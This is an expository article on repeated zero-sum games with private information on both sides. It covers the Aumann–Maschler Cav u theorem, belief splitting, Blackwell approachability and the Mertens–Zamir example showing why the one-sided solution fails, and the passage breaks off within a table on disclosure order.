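# Repeated zero-sum games with private information on both sides: why their value is hard to characterise and what is known about it

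## The game and the ways to define its value

In a repeated zero-sum game with private information on both sides, two players with exactly opposed interests play the same game many times, and each knows something about the payoffs that the other does not. A player can profit from this information only by acting on it, but the opponent sees those actions and can learn from them. When only one player has private information, a theorem from the 1960s determines the value of a long game. When both do, reasonable definitions of the value can give different numbers, so it is not obvious what "the value of the game" should mean.

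### Where the model came from

The model grew out of the nuclear arms talks of the 1960s, when American and Soviet delegations met repeatedly in Geneva to negotiate cuts in their arsenals. Neither side knew how many weapons the other had. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which ran the American side of the talks, asked Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, whether game theory could help. Robert Aumann, who was on the firm's team, recalls in his *Foreword* (2015) to a treatise on repeated games that he and Michael Maschler took on the informational part of the job, studying whether one side could learn anything about the size of the other's arsenal from its tactics in earlier rounds. Richard Stearns joined them later.

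For this they needed a way to model ignorance about the game itself, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. Player 1's choice depends on what he expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what he thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on. John Harsanyi, another member of the team, avoided this regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) by imagining a lottery held before play begins. The lottery gives each player a *type*, which stands for everything that player privately knows. Both players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only his or her own type. Uncertainty about the rules thus becomes uncertainty about the result of a draw, which ordinary game theory could already handle.

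Aumann, Maschler and Stearns joined this idea to the theory of repeated games in reports to the agency dated 1966, 1967 and 1968. The reports were hard to get hold of. They were published as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, only in 1995, with long postscripts on others' work since. In his review of the book, Sorin recalls that in 1978 he knew the reports as codes in other people's footnotes until a colleague gave him copies. The publisher's abstract of the book (vol 1) describes the original disarmament problem as one in which neither side knew even its own payoff from a given agreement, because that payoff depended on the other side's weapons. The mathematical model keeps this feature.

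### A matrix game played once

A finite zero-sum game for two players is a table of numbers. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column at the same moment, and player 2 pays player 1 the number where they cross. A negative number is a payment in the other direction. Here is a small one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 gets 0 if player 2 foresees the row, and player 2 pays at least 1 if player 1 foresees the column. Randomising closes this gap. If player 1 plays Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4, the expected payment is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 against Left and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 against Right. If player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4 and Right with probability 3/4, the expected payment is also 3/4 whatever player 1 does. Such a random choice is a *mixed strategy*, and 3/4 is the *value* of the game.

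John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value, meaning that the most player 1 can secure equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. Karlin and Peres (2015) note in *Game Theory, Alive* that this guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy, that is, the probabilities with which the other chooses each move. Only the outcome of the randomisation has to stay hidden until both have moved.

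Playing this table a hundred times in a row does not change the value per round or the best odds, as Laraki and Sorin note in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*. Repetition matters when the players do not know which table they are playing.

### The repeated game, stage by stage

Player 1 has a finite set of possible types k, and player 2 has a finite set of possible types l. Each pair (k, l) has a payoff matrix G^{kl}, and all the matrices have the same rows and columns. Both players know all the matrices and the *priors*, the probabilities p_k and q_l of the types. Renault, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the course of play as follows.

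1. A lottery draws k with probability p_k and, independently, l with probability q_l.
2. Player 1 learns k and nothing else. Player 2 learns l and nothing else.
3. At each stage player 1 chooses a row i and player 2 simultaneously chooses a column j.
4. Both players see i and j. The amount G^{kl}(i, j) goes onto player 1's account, but neither player sees it, and the next stage begins with the same k and l.

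Game theorists call the public announcement of both actions *full monitoring*. A small example shows why the hidden account is included. Suppose each player has two types, 1 and 2. If the types are equal, the payoff is 1 at Top-Left and 0 elsewhere. If the types differ, the payoff is 1 at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere.

| | Left, types equal | Right, types equal | Left, types differ | Right, types differ |
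|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each player knows only their own type, but the matrix depends on both types. If the players saw the payment after Top-Left, each could tell whether the types are equal and so learn the other's type, even if neither had chosen to disclose it. When payments are hidden, a player can learn about the other's type only from the other's actions. Renault gives the example of a market in which traders bargain over an asset whose final value is revealed only at the end.

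Steps 1 and 2 happen once. If the types were drawn again before every stage, an action would reveal nothing about later types, and the players could treat each stage as a separate one-shot game. Because the types are drawn only once, an action at stage 1 can reveal something that is still true at stage 1,000. Suppose that in the game above all types are equally likely, and player 1 plays Top on type 1 and Bottom on type 2. The expected payoff at the first stage is 1/4, the most player 1 can guarantee there. But the action reveals k to player 2, who already knows l and therefore knows the matrix. From stage 2 on, player 2 can choose the column that contains only zeros. If player 1 had ignored k and tossed a fair coin between Top and Bottom at each stage, the expected payoff would have been 1/4 at every stage.

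The basic model keeps types fixed, but there are intermediate cases between a fixed type and a fresh draw at each stage. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), for example, covers types that change from stage to stage according to known random processes.

### Beliefs and what moves them

A strategy for player 1 specifies the probability of choosing each row, for each type k and each possible record of past actions. Player 2's strategies have the same form, with l in place of k. A strategy is *type-dependent* if these probabilities differ between types, in which case the actions carry information about the player's type.

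Suppose player 1's two types are equally likely, and player 1 plays Top with probability 0.9 on type 1 and 0.3 on type 2. Top comes up with probability 0.6 overall, and type 1 accounts for 0.45 of that. An observer who sees Top should therefore put probability 0.45/0.6 = 3/4 on type 1. After Bottom the figure is 0.05/0.4 = 1/8. These updated probabilities are the *posteriors*. In general, if type k plays row i with probability x^k(i), the posterior on k after i is

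p_k x^k(i) / Σ_{k'} p_{k'} x^{k'}(i).

The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by probability, equals the belief before the action. Here 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 1/2. A player can spread out the opponent's possible beliefs but cannot shift their average. Probabilists call a process with this property a martingale.

Player 2 needs to know player 1's strategy to compute the posterior on k. This is a mild assumption, because a player who uses an optimal strategy in a finite zero-sum game still guarantees the value if the opponent knows that strategy. Since the lottery draws k and l independently, the probabilities of player 2's own moves cancel out of the calculation. After any record of play, the belief about k depends only on that record and player 1's strategy, and the belief about l depends only on the record and player 2's strategy. The two beliefs stay independent. This simplification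 fails when the types are correlated.

### The value when neither player uses the secret

A strategy is *non-revealing* if it never changes the opponent's posterior belief about the player's type. Under full monitoring, this means using the same probabilities for every type, but when players observe each other's actions imperfectly, a strategy can depend on the type and still leave the posterior unchanged.

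Suppose that both players must play this way for one stage. Payoffs count only in expectation, so the players are in effect playing the average of all the matrices, each weighted by its probability. The *non-revealing value* is the value of that averaged matrix:

u(p, q) = max_x min_y Σ_{k,l} p_k q_l G^{kl}(x, y),

where x and y are mixed choices of row and column, and G^{kl}(x, y) is the expected payoff they produce.

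In the example where the payoffs depend on whether the players' types are equal, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, have type 1. The types are equal with probability m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The averaged matrix has m at Top-Left, 1 − m at Bottom-Right and zeros elsewhere. Player 1 should play Top with probability 1 − m, which gives m(1 − m) against either column, so u(p, q) = m(1 − m). When m = 3/4, the averaged matrix is the table from the beginning of the section divided by four, and its value is 3/16.

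u(p, q) is only a benchmark for the repeated game, because player 1 can ignore k but cannot make player 2 ignore l, and player 2 may gain by using l.

### Cav and Vex

Two operations on functions, Cav and Vex, turn this benchmark into statements about what revealing information can achieve. Cav gives the *concave envelope* of a function, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. A function is concave if no straight line between two points of its graph rises above the graph. For example, if the graph is a curve with two humps over beliefs p from 0 to 1, its concave envelope has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top. The string follows the curve up the outer slope of the first hump, crosses the dip in a straight line and follows the curve down the far side of the second hump. Vex gives the *convex envelope*, which is the largest convex function that is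 nowhere above the given one. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly against the curve from below.

When u depends on both p and q, Cav_p u is its concave envelope in p with q fixed, and Vex_q u is its convex envelope in q with p fixed. Cav corresponds to player 1, who wants large payoffs and controls the belief p, and Vex corresponds to player 2, who wants small payoffs and controls q.

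A player can reach the straight parts of the curve's envelope by acting on the type once and ignoring it afterwards. This moves the belief to one of several points whose average is the starting belief. The expected non-revealing value is then the same average of the curve's heights at those points, which is a point on a chord. Player 1 looks for the highest chord over p, and player 2 for the lowest chord over q.

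In the example, fix p = 1/4 and let q vary. As q goes from 0 to 1, m goes from 3/4 to 1/4, and u = m(1 − m) rises from 3/16 to 1/4 at q = 1/2, then falls back to 3/16. Since u is concave in q, its convex envelope is the straight line between its endpoints, so Vex_q u(1/4, q) = 3/16 for every q. If player 2 starts from q = 1/2 and discloses l at the first stage, the belief about l jumps to 0 or 1, and the stage value falls from 1/4 to 3/16 for as long as player 1 keeps k hidden. Player 2 therefore benefits from disclosing l in this game. Since u is also concave in p, Cav_p u = u.

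### Games of known length

Suppose first that both players know the game will last n stages and that the payoff is the average over those stages. The value of this game, called the *n-stage value* v_n(p, q), always exists. Each player can list every complete plan for the whole game in advance, so that choosing a plan is a single move, as Raghavan explains for parlour games in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. With finitely many types, actions and stages there are finitely many plans, so the repeated game is one large matrix game and has a value by von Neumann's theorem.

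The matrix is very large, though, so knowing that v_n exists is of little help in finding it. With two types and two actions each, a plan for player 1 specifies, for each type, a first action and a response to each sequence of actions player 2 might have taken so far. Player 1 has 64 plans with two stages, 16,384 with three, and 2 to the power 2,046 with ten.

A second way to evaluate a long game is to give stage t the weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The weights shrink over time and add up to 1, and a small λ describes patient players. With λ = 0.01, the first hundred stages carry about 63 per cent of the total weight. The *discounted value* v_λ(p, q) also exists, by Maurice Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem.

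Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that v_n as n grows and v_λ as λ goes to 0 converge to the same number, the *limit value* v(p, q). It describes what a long game is worth to players who know how long it will last, or how patient they are, and can choose their strategies accordingly.

### Games of unknown length

A player who does not know the game's length needs a single strategy that works for all sufficiently long games. Player 1 *can guarantee* a number w in the endless game if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy of player 1 and a number N such that, for every n ≥ N and every strategy of player 2, the expected average payoff over the first n stages is at least w − ε. Hiding the type for 900 stages and exploiting it in the last 100 does not meet this definition, because that strategy depends on n being 1,000.

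The *maxmin* of the endless game is the largest number that player 1 can guarantee. Laraki and Sorin also require that player 2 can *defend* it. This means that for every ε > 0 and every strategy of player 1, there are a reply and an N such that the expected average stays below the maxmin plus ε for all n ≥ N. The reply may depend on player 1's strategy but must be the same for all long horizons. The *minmax* is defined symmetrically, as the smallest number to which player 2 can hold the average with one strategy for all long horizons, with the added requirement that player 1 can defend it.

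If player 1 can guarantee w, then v_n is at least w − ε for every large n, and the same argument works for player 2 from the other side. So

maxmin ≤ v ≤ minmax.

When the two ends coincide, the number they share is the *uniform value*. It is the strongest kind of solution because, for any ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that guarantees the value to within ε in every sufficiently long game, and v_n and v_λ both converge to it. In the example above, the uniform value is p(1 − p).

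Other games have no value when play never ends. The argument that proves v_n exists fails there because the list of plans is infinite and the long-run average does not depend on any initial stretch of play, however long. Aumann explains, in a passage of the foreword quoted in the post *Repeated Games, by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin, Shmuel Zamir* (2015), that each side does best to hold back its information until the other has used its own. A side loses nothing by waiting when there is always more play to come, but it does in a game of n stages, because a secret is worthless after the last one.

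## Private information on one side: the solved case

Suppose player 2 has only one type, so only player 1 has private information. Each type k of player 1 has one payoff matrix G^k, and the non-revealing value u(p) is the value of the averaged matrix G(p) = Σ_k p_k G^k. Aumann and Maschler proved that, for every prior p, this game has a uniform value equal to Cav u(p).

By the theorem, the value of the infinitely repeated game at prior p is the height at p of the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. The shape of u also determines how much player 1 should disclose. In *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, Tomala (2021) gives a game in which Top gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and Bottom gives 0 for type a, whatever the column, and the reverse holds for type b. Here u(p) = max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of type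 a. This function is convex and its envelope is 1 everywhere. Player 1 should act on the type at every stage, because player 2 can do nothing with the information. In the game from the previous section with player 2's type fixed at 1, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so player 1 should ignore the type at every stage.

### A game that calls for partial disclosure

The following game, from Renault, lies between these extremes. Types a and b are equally likely.

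| | Left, type a | Middle, type a | Right, type a | Left, type b | Middle, type b | Right, type b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals the type, player 2 plays Middle against type a and Left against type b, and the payoff is 0 from then on. If player 1 ignores the type, the players are in effect playing the averaged matrix, whose rows are both (2, 2, 0). Player 2 then plays Right, and the expected payoff is also 0.

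Player 1 can do better with a lottery. With type a, player 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and with type b these probabilities are swapped. Player 1 then plays the chosen row at every stage, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 knows this plan and sees Top, player 2 believes the type is a with probability 3/4, and the Top row of the averaged matrix is (3, 1, 1). After Bottom the belief is 1/4, and the Bottom row is (1, 3, 1). Player 2's expected loss is therefore at least 1 per stage in every column. After Top, for example, Middle would lose nothing if the type were certainly a, but the type is b with probability 1/4, and then Middle loses 4.

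For a general prior p, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. Its graph is M-shaped, with zeros at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 and peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The graph of Cav u is flat between the peaks, so Cav u(1/2) = 1. The lottery moves the belief to either 1/4 or 3/4, where u peaks.

The theorem concerns long games. In a one-stage game, player 1 should play Top with type a and Bottom with type b, because player 2 sees the row too late to use it. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2 whichever column player 2 chooses, so v_1(1/2) = 2.

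### Splitting a belief

The odds in the lottery come from a general recipe, the *splitting lemma*. Player 1 wants to move the belief to one of several points p_s, each with probability λ_s. Since the average of the posteriors always equals the prior, the points must satisfy p = Σ_s λ_s p_s. The lemma is the converse: player 1 can produce every such collection of beliefs. When the type is k, player 1 draws s with probability

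x^k(s) = λ_s p_s(k) / p_k.

This works because type k and message s occur together with probability p_k x^k(s) = λ_s p_s(k). Summing over types shows that s has probability λ_s, so the posterior probability of k after s is p_s(k). In the example, p_a = 1/2 and the first message has λ_s = 1/2 and p_s(a) = 3/4, so type a draws that message with probability 3/4.

After drawing s, player 1 ignores k and plays an optimal row mixture of the averaged matrix G(p_s) at every stage. This yields at least u(p_s) per stage given s, and so at least Σ_s λ_s u(p_s) on average over s. The best choice of the points p_s and weights λ_s gives Cav u(p). Player 1 does not have to announce s. As Tomala argues, a player 2 who cannot see s has fewer strategies than one who can, and so cannot do better. Because the guarantee holds at every stage, v_n(p) ≥ Cav u(p) for every n, and player 1 can also guarantee Cav u(p)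 in the endless game.

By the same argument, if player 1 can guarantee f(p) for each prior p, then player 1 can also guarantee Cav f(p) by splitting first. The value of such a game is therefore concave in p. Sorin and Zamir (2015), in *Full Information on One Side*, prove this in general for zero-sum games, one-shot or repeated, in which only the maximising player learns the type.

Economists later made splitting the basis of *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of a sender who chooses what evidence a decision maker will see. The sender has to commit to the lottery in public, because the result depends on the decision maker believing it. Player 1 does not need to commit, because the lottery secures Cav u(p) whatever player 2 believes about it.

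### A belief can move only so much

We still have to show why player 1 cannot get more in the long run. Fix a strategy of player 1 and suppose that player 2 knows it. Let P_t(k) be the probability that player 2 assigns to type k after t stages. Each P_t(k) is a martingale.

The expected squared changes in P_t(k) over n stages add up to at most p_k(1 − p_k), however large n is. Because P_t(k) is a martingale, its expected squared change at one stage equals the increase in the expected value of P_t(k)². Summing these increases over n stages gives the expected value of P_n(k)² minus p_k². Since P_n(k) lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most P_n(k), whose expected value is p_k, so the total is at most p_k − p_k² = p_k(1 − p_k).

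With a prior of 1/2, the budget is 1/4. Full disclosure moves the belief by 1/2 in one step and uses the whole budget. The lottery in the example moves the belief by 1/4 and uses 1/16. If player 1 shifted the belief by 0.1 at every stage, the budget would be used up after 25 stages.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the bound on squares into one on ordinary distances. Define the movement at a stage as the sum, over all types, of the absolute change in probability. Then the expected movement per stage, averaged over n stages, is at most

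Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n.

For two equally likely types this is 1/√n, or 0.01 per stage over 10,000 stages.

### What player 1 gains by using the type

Under full monitoring, player 1 can use the type only to the extent that player 2's belief moves. Suppose that at some stage type k plays the row mixture x^k, and let x̄ be the average of these mixtures, weighted by the current belief. The distance between x^k and x̄, summed over the rows and averaged over the types, measures how strongly the play depends on the type. By Bayes' rule, it equals the expected movement of the belief at that stage, summed over the types. In the previous section's illustration, the two types played Top with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so each type differs from it by 0.3 on each row, a distance of 0.6. The belief moves from 1/2 to 3/4 with probability 0.6 and to 1/8 with probability 0.4, so its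 expected movement is also 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

At each stage, player 2 can play an optimal column mixture of G(P_t), the matrix averaged with the current belief. If player 1 used x̄ for every type, the expected payoff would be at most u(P_t). Using x^k instead can add at most M times the expected movement of the belief, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. Over n stages these additions average at most M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n.

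The terms u(P_t) are harmless too. Each is at most Cav u(P_t), and since Cav u is concave and the average of P_t is p, the expectation of Cav u(P_t) is at most Cav u(p). Together with player 1's guarantee this gives

Cav u(p) ≤ v_n(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n,

so v_n(p) converges to Cav u(p).

In this argument, player 2 knows player 1's strategy. This does not change v_n, because an optimal strategy in a game of known length guarantees player 1 the value even if player 2 knows that strategy.

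In the example, M = 4, so the upper bound at prior 1/2 is 1 + 4/√n, which falls to 1.1 after 1,600 stages. The bound is often loose, and the actual speed of convergence depends on the game. Renault adds that v_n never rises with n, so the informed player's advantage cannot grow as the game gets longer.

### Replaying a finite game in blocks

Player 2 can build a single strategy that works for every long horizon. Player 2 fixes a number n, plays an optimal strategy of the n-stage game, and repeats it in every block of n stages, ignoring what happened in earlier blocks.

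Player 2 can safely forget earlier blocks even though player 1 remembers them. When player 2 uses an optimal strategy of the n-stage game, the average of the best payoffs each type of player 1 could get, weighted by the prior, is at most v_n(p). Player 2 plays the same way in every block, so nothing player 1 did earlier can raise these best payoffs. The expected average payoff over each block is therefore at most v_n(p). If play stops in the middle of a block, the unfinished block has negligible weight once the horizon is long.

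Player 2 can therefore guarantee v_n(p) for every n, and so can guarantee amounts arbitrarily close to their limit, Cav u(p). Player 1 can also guarantee Cav u(p), so it is the uniform value, which proves the theorem. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, describes a refinement with growing blocks, in which player 2 plays optimally in the one-stage game, then the two-stage game, then the three-stage game, and so on. This single strategy holds the long-run average payoff down to Cav u(p) itself. Playing in blocks relies on player 2 having no private information, since a player who reveals information in one block cannot hide it again in the next.

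### Bluffing, and a strategy that ignores beliefs

Block replay is enough to prove the theorem but is of little practical use to a player, because it requires an optimal strategy of a long finite game. Playing optimally against the current belief is simpler but unsafe in the infinitely repeated game, because player 2 does not know player 1's strategy and so cannot compute the posterior belief.

In the example, player 2 can lose a lot by guessing player 1's strategy wrongly. Suppose player 2 expects the 3/4–1/4 lottery. After Top, player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to type a and plays Middle, which is optimal at that belief. After Bottom, player 2 plays Left for the corresponding reason. If player 1 instead plays Bottom forever with type a and Top forever with type b, player 2 pays 4 at every stage after the first. Player 2 never finds out, because the rows played are consistent with the expected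 lottery and the payments are hidden.

Aumann and Maschler avoided beliefs by using a theorem on vector payoffs that Blackwell had proved a decade earlier in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). After each stage, player 2 can use the two actions to work out the payoff under every matrix, and keep a running average for each possible type of player 1. Player 2 tries to keep all these averages low at once.

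The caps on the averages come from a tangent to Cav u at the prior p. With two types, the tangent is a straight line that touches the envelope at p and never falls below it. Let c_k be its height where type k is certain. Then Σ_k p_k c_k = Cav u(p), and Σ_k q_k c_k ≥ u(q) for every belief q. If player 2 can keep the average payoff under each matrix G^k at or below c_k, the expected payoff is at most Cav u(p), whatever player 1 knows or does.

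Tomala gives the rule for doing so in its most concrete form. Let g_k be the running average under G^k, and let e_k be the amount by which it exceeds c_k, or zero if it does not. Player 2 sets

q_k = e_k / Σ_j e_j

and plays an optimal column mixture of G(q) at the next stage. If no average is above its cap, player 2 may play anything. The vector q has the form of a belief, but it is only a set of weights that concentrates player 2's effort on the matrices where the average is too high.

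In the example with prior 1/2, the envelope equals 1 near the prior, so both caps are 1. Suppose player 2 begins with Right.

1. If player 1 plays Top, the payoffs are 2 under type a and −2 under type b. Only the average for type a is above its cap, so q puts all its weight on a, and player 2 answers with Middle, the optimal column of G^a.
2. Middle pays 0 under type a and 4 under type b, whichever row player 1 chooses. Each matrix has now paid 2 in total, so both averages are exactly 1.
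3. If player 1 begins with Bottom, the payoffs are −2 and 2. Player 2 answers with Left, which pays 4 and 0, and the averages are again both 1.
4. Neither average is above its cap, so player 2 is free to play Right again and start over.

After any even number of stages, the average payoff is 1 for either type, and player 1 gains nothing by bluffing. Since v_n is never below Cav u, this proves that v_n(1/2) = 1 for every even n.

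The caps can differ between types. At prior 1/8 the envelope is the line 4p, so player 2 caps the average payoff at 4 against type a and at 0 against type b. Playing Left forever achieves both caps. The expected payoff is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, which is Cav u(1/8).

### Why the rule works in general

Blackwell's theorem concerns a player who wants the running average of vector payoffs to come arbitrarily close to a target set, whatever the opponent does. A set for which this is possible is *approachable*. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2013) states the condition for convex sets in terms of one-stage play and half-spaces, where a half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. A convex set is approachable if and only if, for every half-space that contains it, the player has a single mixed action that keeps the expected payoff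 vector inside that half-space against every action of the opponent.

The strategy follows from the condition. When the running average lies outside the target, the player finds the nearest point of the target and the half-space whose boundary passes through that point, at right angles to the line from the average. The player then chooses the mixed action for this half-space. The next payoff vector falls, in expectation, on the target's side of the boundary, and pulls the average back. If d_n is the distance from the target after n stages, the expected value of d_{n+1}², given the play so far, is at most

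(n/(n + 1))² d_n² + 4M²/(n + 1)²,

where M now stands for the greatest length of a payoff vector. The first term shrinks the old distance, and the second is the effect of one new payoff. By induction the expected distance after n stages is at most 2M/√n.

Player 2's target is the set of vectors z in which no coordinate z_k exceeds its cap c_k. Blackwell's condition only needs to be checked for half-spaces of the form Σ_k q_k z_k ≤ Σ_k q_k c_k, with nonnegative weights q_k that sum to 1. If player 2 plays optimally in G(q), the weighted payoff is at most u(q), which is at most Σ_k q_k c_k because the tangent never falls below u. The condition therefore holds, and player 2 can keep the average payoff over n stages to at most Cav u(p) + 2M/√n without knowing player 1's strategy.

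Renault credits the proof that this strategy is optimal to Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*. Kohlberg's paper also covers games in which player 2 does not see player 1's action and so cannot compute the payoff vector of a stage, which means Blackwell's strategy does not apply directly. *"Cav u" and the Dual Game* gives a different proof that also uses the tangents to Cav u. It derives the limit of the finite values by Fenchel duality, which describes a curve through its tangent lines.

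Player 2's side of the theorem depends on payoffs that add up stage by stage. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, replace the average with other long-run criteria, such as whether successes in a research programme occur more often than some threshold. They require only that changing finitely many actions never changes the payoff. The most player 1 can secure is still Cav u(p), and one disclosure at the start is enough to secure it. Player 2 has no stage payoffs to track, and instead plays a strategy that is nearly optimal at the current belief, revising it whenever the belief has moved noticeably. The belief eventually settles down, so player 2 eventually stops revising. But player 2 must know player 1's strategy to compute the belief, so this reply defends Cav u(p) without guaranteeing it. Castellon Koltun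 and colleagues also give an example, with players who move in turn, in which the game has no value even though only one player has a secret.

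## Why the one-sided solution fails with two informed players

The solution for one informed player depends on player 2 having no private information. Player 2 can replay a finite game in blocks because each block starts from the same beliefs as the last, and a single envelope in p describes the outcome because p is the only belief that changes. If player 2 also has a type, l, neither step works. When player 2 uses l, they reveal some information about it, so the next block starts from a different q. The value must now be concave in p and convex in q, and how much each player should disclose depends on what the other has disclosed.

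### A game in which both types matter

Mertens and Zamir gave the following example in 1971, and Renault uses it too. Each player has two equally likely types.

| Types (k, l) | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
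| (2, 1) | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The Top row is all zeros when the types are equal, and the Bottom row is all zeros when they differ. Player 1 can always get 0 by choosing the zero row, but has to know both types to know which one it is.

Player 2 wants a column with −1 in the other row, and knowing either k or l is enough to find one. If l = 1, column 1 has −1 there whatever k is, and if l = 2, column 2 does. If k = 1, column 4 has −1 there whatever l is, and if k = 2, column 3 does. Player 2 knows l and can use it to choose between columns 1 and 2, but that choice reveals l to player 1. Choosing between columns 3 and 4 does not reveal l, but player 2 can choose well between them only after learning something about k.

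### Why replaying a finite game fails

In the one-stage game, player 2 plays column 1 on type 1 and column 2 on type 2. Player 1 does not know l and picks the row of zeros half the time, so the expected payoff is −1/2. Player 2 cannot lower it further, because no entry is below −1 and player 1 can pick the row of zeros with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin. So v_1(1/2, 1/2) = −1/2.

If player 2 had no type, repeating an optimal one-stage strategy would hold player 1 to v_1 at every stage. Here it does so only at the first stage, because player 2's column reveals l. Player 1 then knows both k and l and picks the row of zeros at every later stage, so the average payoff over n stages is −1/(2n), which tends to 0.

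The one-sided proof relies on player 1 learning nothing in one block that can raise the best payoffs available in the next. This holds only if player 2's moves in a block carry no information about later moves. When player 2's strategy depends on l, player 1 enters the second block with a posterior q′ instead of the prior q, and can choose a better reply to the same strategy.

Player 2 could start each block with a strategy that is optimal at the new belief, but v_n is convex in q, so the average of v_n(p, q′) over the possible posteriors q′ is at least v_n(p, q) and may be well above it. In the example, one stage of optimal play moves q to 0 or 1, and at either belief the one-stage value is 0, since player 1 then knows the whole matrix.

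Block replay still works if player 2 ignores l. Then q stays fixed, the one-sided theorem applies, and player 2 can guarantee Cav_p u(p, q). Similarly, player 1 can guarantee Vex_q u(p, q) by ignoring k. Because each strategy ignores the player's own information, neither guarantee needs to equal the value.

### The non-revealing value of the example

Let p be the probability that k = 1 and q the probability that l = 1. When neither player uses the type, the players face the average of the four matrices. Only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) contribute to its Top row, which is

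(p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q) × (1, −1, 1, −1) = (p − q) × (1, −1, 1, −1).

Only the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) contribute to the Bottom row, which is

((1 − p)(1 − q) − pq) × (1, −1, −1, 1) = (1 − p − q) × (1, −1, −1, 1).

The four columns contain every combination of signs, so whatever the signs of p − q and 1 − p − q, player 2 has a column in which neither entry is positive. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, that column gives −x|p − q| − (1 − x)|p + q − 1|. Player 1 does best to put all the weight on the row with the smaller loss, and therefore

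u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |p + q − 1|).

There is a simpler way to read this formula. Let p* be the smaller of p and 1 − p, the probability of player 1's less likely type. It measures how much doubt remains about k, from 0 when player 2 is certain to 1/2 when both types are equally likely. Define q* in the same way for l. Replacing p by 1 − p only swaps the two distances in the formula, so

u(p, q) = −|p* − q*|.

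Player 1's loss per stage is the difference between the two doubts, so player 1 wants them equal and player 2 wants them far apart. By disclosing information, a player can lower the average doubt about his or her own type but cannot raise it, because p* is concave in p and q* is concave in q.

### Why one envelope is not enough

With two informed players, each can apply the splitting argument to the belief about his or her own type. Therefore v_n is concave in p and convex in q for every n, and so is its limit v. Neither single envelope has both properties in this example.

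Cav_p u is too high to be the value at p = q = 1/4. It equals 0 there, as it does wherever p* is at least q*, because player 1 can lower the doubt about k until it matches the doubt about l. But player 2 can split q = 1/4 into 0 and 1/2 with equal probability. Cav_p u is still 0 at q = 0, but it is −1/4 at q = 1/2, because the doubt about l is then 1/2 and player 1 cannot raise the doubt about k from 1/4 to match it. Player 2 can thus hold player 1 to −1/8 on average.

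Vex_q u, by contrast, can be too low. At p = q = 1/2 it is −1/2, because player 2 can disclose l and leave a gap of 1/2 between the doubts. But player 1 can do better by splitting p into 1/4 and 3/4, where Vex_q u is −1/4.

Blackwell's strategy runs into the same difficulty. Its caps on the average payoff against each type of player 1 come from a tangent to the envelope in p, which now also depends on q. At p = 1/4 and q = 1/2, the caps are 1/2 for type 1 and −1/2 for type 2, and player 2 can stay within them by playing column 3 at every stage. If player 2 uses columns 1 and 2 to exploit his knowledge of l, player 1 of type 2 learns l and gets 0 from then on, which exceeds the cap of −1/2. As Laraki and Sorin describe it, player 2 has to control one payoff for each possible k while also moving the belief q through his own play.

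The limit on how far a belief can move now holds for both players, so at nearly all stages of a long game both must act almost as if they had no type. The one-sided proof then needed only that the expected value of Cav u could not rise above its starting level, however player 1 moved p. Here player 2 also moves q, which can raise Cav_p u. For example, at p = 1/4 and q = 1/2, Cav_p u is −1/4, but it rises to 0 if player 2 discloses l.

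### Who discloses first

To see how much depends on the other player's disclosure, suppose each player may disclose information about the type once and must ignore the type afterwards. The prior is (1/2, 1/2), so both doubts start at 1/2.

If player 1 discloses first, only player 2 has a secret left to use. By the one-sided theorem with the roles reversed, a long game is then worth Vex_q u at the new p. Player 2 can respond by disclosing nothing, which leaves q* at 1/2, or by disclosing l fully, which lowers q* to 0.

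| Doubt player 1 leaves about k | Payoff if player 2 keeps l hidden | Payoff if player 2 discloses l | Player 2's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (nothing disclosed) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
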